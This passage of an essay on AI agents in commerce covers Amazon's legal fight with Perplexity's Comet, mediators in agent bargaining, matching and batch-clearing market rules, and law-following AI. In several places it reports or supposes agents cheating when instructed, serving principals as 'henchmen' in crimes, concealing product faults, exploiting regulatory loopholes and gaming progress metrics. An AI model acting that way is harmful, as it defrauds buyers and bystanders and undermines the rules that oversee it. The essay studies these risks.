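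The ruling depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and requests Amazon's pages itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contact Amazon directly. OpenAI's Dots, by contrast, each have a computer in the cloud, so a court might decide that OpenAI, not the shopper, is accessing the shop.

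The appeals court said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In September it left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). But Amazon can still set conditions for using its site. Within two weeks of that decision, on 20 September, it began to block Muse, telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had accepted. The next day it filed a new complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rest on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

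Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It says Meta's AI assistant, Muse, does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. This objection is harder to separate from Amazon's own interests, because it sells advertising and offers a rival agent that buys from other shops. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship.

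A shop that bans AI agents does little harm if many others admit them. Suppose five shops sell the same coffee machine, and each shop's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120. The lowest price averages about $87. If one shop bans agents, the lowest of the other four averages $88. If four do, the buyer's agent pays $100 on average. The invisible-hand defense can therefore still hold if some shops ban agents, but it is doubtful if most do, or if one that does is far larger than the rest.

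A right of entry for every agent would also cause problems, because The RealReal needs some way to exclude an agent that renews reservations for hours. One compromise would let shops set rules of conduct for all agents, including their own, and exclude only agents that break them. Agents would then have to identify themselves, which they have little reason to do while it gets them blocked. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits what the largest platforms may do to competitors, could support such a compromise, but the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the Act does not clearly categorise AI agents.

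### Mediators

Laws and access rules mostly restrain agents one at a time. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) use the term "mediator" for someone who instead changes the situation in which people choose their agents. A mediator might be a platform that bans a tool, charges for it or recommends what each side should use.

In the main example, two firms use agents to bargain over a contract. Firm A chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Firm B has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The cells show what each firm earns after paying for its agent.

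| | B: strong model | B: cheap model | B: strong model and tool | B: cheap model and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: strong model** | A 3.91, B 4.23 | A 3.41, B 4.81 | A 2.82, B 4.64 | A 2.51, B 5.04 |
| **A: cheap model** | A 4.84, B 2.24 | A 4.62, B 3.85 | A 4.05, B 2.36 | A 3.90, B 3.90 |

Firm A earns more with the cheap model in every column. Firm B earns the most in both rows with the cheap model and the tool. The firms therefore end up in the bottom right cell with 3.90 each, although both would earn more if they used strong models without the tool.

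If the platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but A earns 4.62 and B 3.85, and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The tool had added less to the firms' joint gain than it cost, but B bought it because it also gave B a larger share. B would object to the ban because it loses 0.05, but A gains 0.72 and could easily compensate B. Instead of banning the tool, the platform could add a charge of slightly more than 0.05 for using it. B would then give it up, and nobody would pay the charge.

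Some mediators need only make a promise. In another example, the firms must choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use ordinary language, A gets 5 and B gets 3. If both use the structured format, A gets 3 and B gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2, and this may well happen if they choose independently. A mediator can promise A a bonus of 6 if A uses ordinary language and B does not. A then does best with ordinary language whatever B does. B can foresee this, so B uses it too, and the mediator never pays the bonus. A fairer mediator could toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Each would earn 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

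These figures are invented, and a real platform would have to estimate them. In a different market, looking up prices might be worth far more than it costs, and the first welfare theorem requires well-informed traders. A mediator that counted only the earnings of two rival sellers could also help them collude, since both earn more if they keep prices high. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can affect outsiders and suggest including them as players in the game. Somebody then has to decide which outsiders to include and estimate their losses.

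### Rules that make honesty loyal

A mediator needs less information if its procedure gives loyal agents no reason to lie. Deferred acceptance, the matching procedure that Shahidi and colleagues want agents to make more practical, can remove the reason to lie for agents on one side of a market.

Suppose agents for three families, Ann's, Ben's and Cal's, apply to three schools with one place each. Ann and Ben both prefer North, then South, then West. Cal prefers South, then North, then West. North ranks Ben first, Ann second and Cal third, and South ranks Ann first.

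Under an older procedure, each school first fills its place from the children who listed it as their first choice. If every agent is honest, North takes Ben, South takes Cal, and Ann gets West, her last choice. Ann would have got South if her agent had falsely listed it first, so a loyal agent would lie.

With deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants only provisionally. Ann and Ben apply to North, which holds Ben. Ann then applies to South, which drops Cal to make room for her. Cal then applies to North, which keeps Ben, so Cal ends up at West. Ann gets South by ranking the schools truthfully, and no family can get a better result by lying about its preferences. According to Chen and colleagues, school districts adopted such procedures partly to protect sincere families from sophisticated ones. The same procedures could protect people with weak agents. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem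 rules out an equally good procedure for two agents haggling over a car. Even in deferred acceptance, schools can sometimes gain by misreporting their own rankings.

Language models have had mixed results in matching markets. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh tested in 2025 whether models could find stable matches, meaning matches in which no two parties would both prefer each other to their current partners. Even the best models often failed to repair unstable matches in large markets. Newer models may do better, but this need not matter much, because ordinary software can compute the matches from preferences that the agents report. Inaccurate reports are the bigger problem. Anthropic's book-trading agents often misjudged their principals' tastes, and even a perfect matching procedure would act on such mistakes.

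### A market designed as a whole

Chen and colleagues' *The Market Is the Reward* tests whether designers should choose a market's rules as a set. In their simulation, a sponsor runs a market in bets on whether particular datasets will be released within 12 days. The sponsor has a fixed budget for paying a monitor to look for evidence, supporting trading, and reviewing how each bet should settle. Ten people have strong agents, ten have weak ones, and ten trade slowly without agents. A score rises as prices get closer to the truth and falls by half a point for each wrongly settled bet.

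In one version, each part of the market pursued its own goal. For example, the monitor maximised its pay and the exchange maximised its trading volume. In the other, the designers chose all the rules together to maximise the overall score, subject to a limit on slow traders' losses. This joint design raised the average score by 79 percent, from 2.62 to 4.69, and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

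Nearly all of this gain came from batch clearing, which collects orders for a while and then executes them at a single price, removing the advantage of being first. If news raises the value of a bet from 50 to 80 cents, a fast agent in a continuous market can buy from someone who is still asking 50. In a batch, several informed agents bid against each other, and the slow seller gets something closer to 80. With continuous trading, the jointly designed market scored only 2.53. Batch clearing also turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2.

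Chen and colleagues then had two Claude models read the news and estimate the odds in six of the worlds. Batch clearing still raised the overall score in all six, but it no longer protected slow traders, who did slightly worse under it. The Claude models held more moderate beliefs than the simple programs and did not trade as far ahead of the slow traders, so the rule had less to correct. Market rules that protect people may therefore stop doing so as agents change.

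Paying the monitor for every report led to more wrongly settled bets, as the researchers had more or less built the simulation to show. With Claude agents, the payment rule also had a less predictable effect on the earnings gap between people with stronger and weaker models. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, people represented by the stronger model made about $12.50 more per run than those with the weaker one. When the monitor was paid per report, the gap was $2.90 and could have been chance. Better evidence made the market more accurate but also made a better agent worth more, so a designer who cares about equality may have to address that advantage separately.

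The researchers chose every parameter, and no real people took part. They did not test whether averaging the agents' forecasts would have worked as well as a market. The results are better evidence that rules interact than that any particular rule is good.

### Separate economies for agents

A more ambitious proposal would give agents a partly separate economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and co-authors classify such economies by whether they are designed or emerge on their own, and by how easily money and effects pass between them and the human economy. They expect a large agent economy to emerge on its own with few barriers, so a crash among agents could quickly spread to people. They would prefer that designers decide in advance what may pass between the two economies.

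One of their ideas is to give every agent the same amount of a virtual currency to spend in auctions for scarce resources. This would address the unfairness that Pareto efficiency does not measure. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, nobody will prefer another person's bundle to their own, because they could have bought that bundle instead. In the dispute over delivery vans, the outsider with only $2 to spare would have as much to bid as the traders.

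A similar system already works among people. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, gives its members a currency that they can use only to bid for donated food. Food banks in greater need get more of it. Chen and colleagues point out that daily sealed bidding lets food banks compete even if they have no staff to watch an auction.

The boundary is difficult to maintain. If people can sell their virtual currency for dollars, the rich will buy it and budgets will stop being equal. A ban on such sales would give loyal agents a reason to disguise them, perhaps by overpaying for something else. Equal budgets also don't make agents equally skilled. Tomašev and co-authors also suggest "mission economies", in which designers reward agents for progress towards a shared goal such as curing a disease. These would need a good measure of progress, because agents would compete to raise whatever number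 the designers chose.

### Which limits belong inside the agent?

All these proposals leave the agent loyal and change its surroundings. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors instead want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when a principal orders them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes for their principals, with neither the conscience nor the fear of prison that stops many human employees.

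Building agents that follow the law seems technically possible, at least for plain fraud. Wang and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.5 to cheat hardly increased how often it cheated, whereas telling GPT-5.4 to cheat did. A law-following agent can still be loyal within the law. Desai and Riedl's proposal would complement the legal duties that protect everyone else by adding duties to the principal.

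However, the law is sometimes a poor guide, as the leaking car shows, and its requirements are not always clear. A law-following Comet assistant would presumably have stopped shopping on Amazon after the order in March and started again in August, though only a court's reading of one word had changed. The idea from O'Keefe and co-authors is most convincing for serious offences whose definitions few people dispute.

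Whether an agent needs built-in limits depends on how well outside punishment works. A penalty deters cheating if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. The agents in Wang and colleagues' market earned about $13 more a week when told to cheat. If investigators caught one cheat in 50, a penalty above $650 would be enough. But if an agent could help a principal who owned only $50,000 do $10 million of damage, no fine he could pay would match the harm.

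How quickly regulators act also matters. Suppose a developer's agents make 10,000 sales a day and defraud the buyer in 1 percent of them. If a regulator takes 90 days to notice and stop the fraud, 9,000 people will have lost money. Refunds can repair much of the damage if the records are good and the developer can pay, but they cannot undo a leak of private messages or a death from a poison that an agent helped to make.

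Limits built into the agent are therefore most important for harms that are irreversible, too large for the culprit to pay for, or invisible to the victims. They are also useful where the law has no remedy, as with tacit collusion. Audits and lawsuits work better against hidden commissions and broken contracts. A charge for delivery-van noise also works better than a limit built into the agent, because the agent doesn't know whom the noise disturbs.

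A limit built into an agent does not protect others if the principal can remove it or choose an agent without it. Anyone can download and retrain some capable models. Rules requiring built-in limits therefore need outside enforcement, for example by marketplaces that admit only certified agents.

### Competition over loyalty

Developers will write many of the rules themselves, and they compete for customers. A seller with a leaking car would prefer an agent that conceals the leak. If developers lose such customers to less scrupulous rivals, each has a reason to relax its rules.

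Identification could reverse this competition. Suppose buyers can see whether a seller's agent is certified to disclose known faults. Owners of sound cars will want a certified agent, since they lose nothing by using one and it reassures buyers. Buyers will then suspect that anyone without one is hiding a fault, perhaps one much worse than a leak. An owner whose car only leaks would do better to disclose the leak and lose $300 than to be suspected of hiding something worse. This applies Milgrom and Roberts's argument about the silent seller to the choice of an agent. The argument fails if certificates are easy to fake or most buyers ignore them.

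The argument works because the buyer bears the risk and can pay less or go elsewhere. It does not apply to people outside the bargain. If both sides save money by using a noisy delivery firm, neither will look for an agent that refuses to hire one, and a developer who offers such an agent will lose customers on both sides of the market. Legislators therefore have a stronger reason to set limits that protect outsiders than limits that protect the other party to the bargain.

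### Who keeps the rules?

Loyal agents can search any rule for loopholes. The proposed EU limit on personalised prices applies when a seller knows that a customer is vulnerable, but it does not oblige the seller to collect extra data to find out. A seller's agent would serve its principal by estimating what each customer will pay while avoiding any information that reveals whether the customer is vulnerable. A human lawyer might notice the same loophole, but an agent could check every new rule for loopholes within minutes of its publication.

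One response is to let officials change rules quickly. The proposed Act lists banned manipulative designs, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. This also moves power from elected legislators to officials, whom companies can lobby.

Agents can help with the lobbying too. Suppose a change in the rules would earn each of ten firms $100,000 and cost each of a million consumers $2. The change would do twice as much harm as good, but each firm has far more reason to fight for it than any consumer has to fight against it. Even if an agent can write to a legislator for a cent, a consumer gains from sending a letter only if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of changing the result, and one letter among a million does not. A firm could spend $1,000 for a 1 percent chance and break even. Cheap agents would lower the cost of lobbying for everyone without removing this imbalance,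 and a legislator who receives a million automated letters may stop reading them.

Companies may also write the rules into software before legislators act. Busch recommends "compliance by protocol", which means building consent, disclosure and redress into the technical standards that agents use to trade. Such rules would be largely self-enforcing, since an agent that ignored them could not complete a purchase. But whoever controls the standard would decide what counts as consent and what buyers are told. A platform that also sells goods or supplies agents would have a conflict of interest if it controlled the standard.

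Chen and colleagues would keep the power to settle disputes separate from any business that profits from the trading, even when a single system would be cheaper. They would also name the acceptable sources of evidence before trading starts, allow time to challenge proposed decisions, and change the rules only on a public schedule. American law leaves much of this to the marketplace, because courts usually enforce contracts that send customers' complaints to arbitration.

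Busch acknowledges that early rules may suit the technology badly, but thinks waiting is now the greater risk. The EU passed its main laws on online platforms after a few companies had already come to dominate the market, which made intervention difficult and costly. Trade between AI agents has not yet reached that stage.
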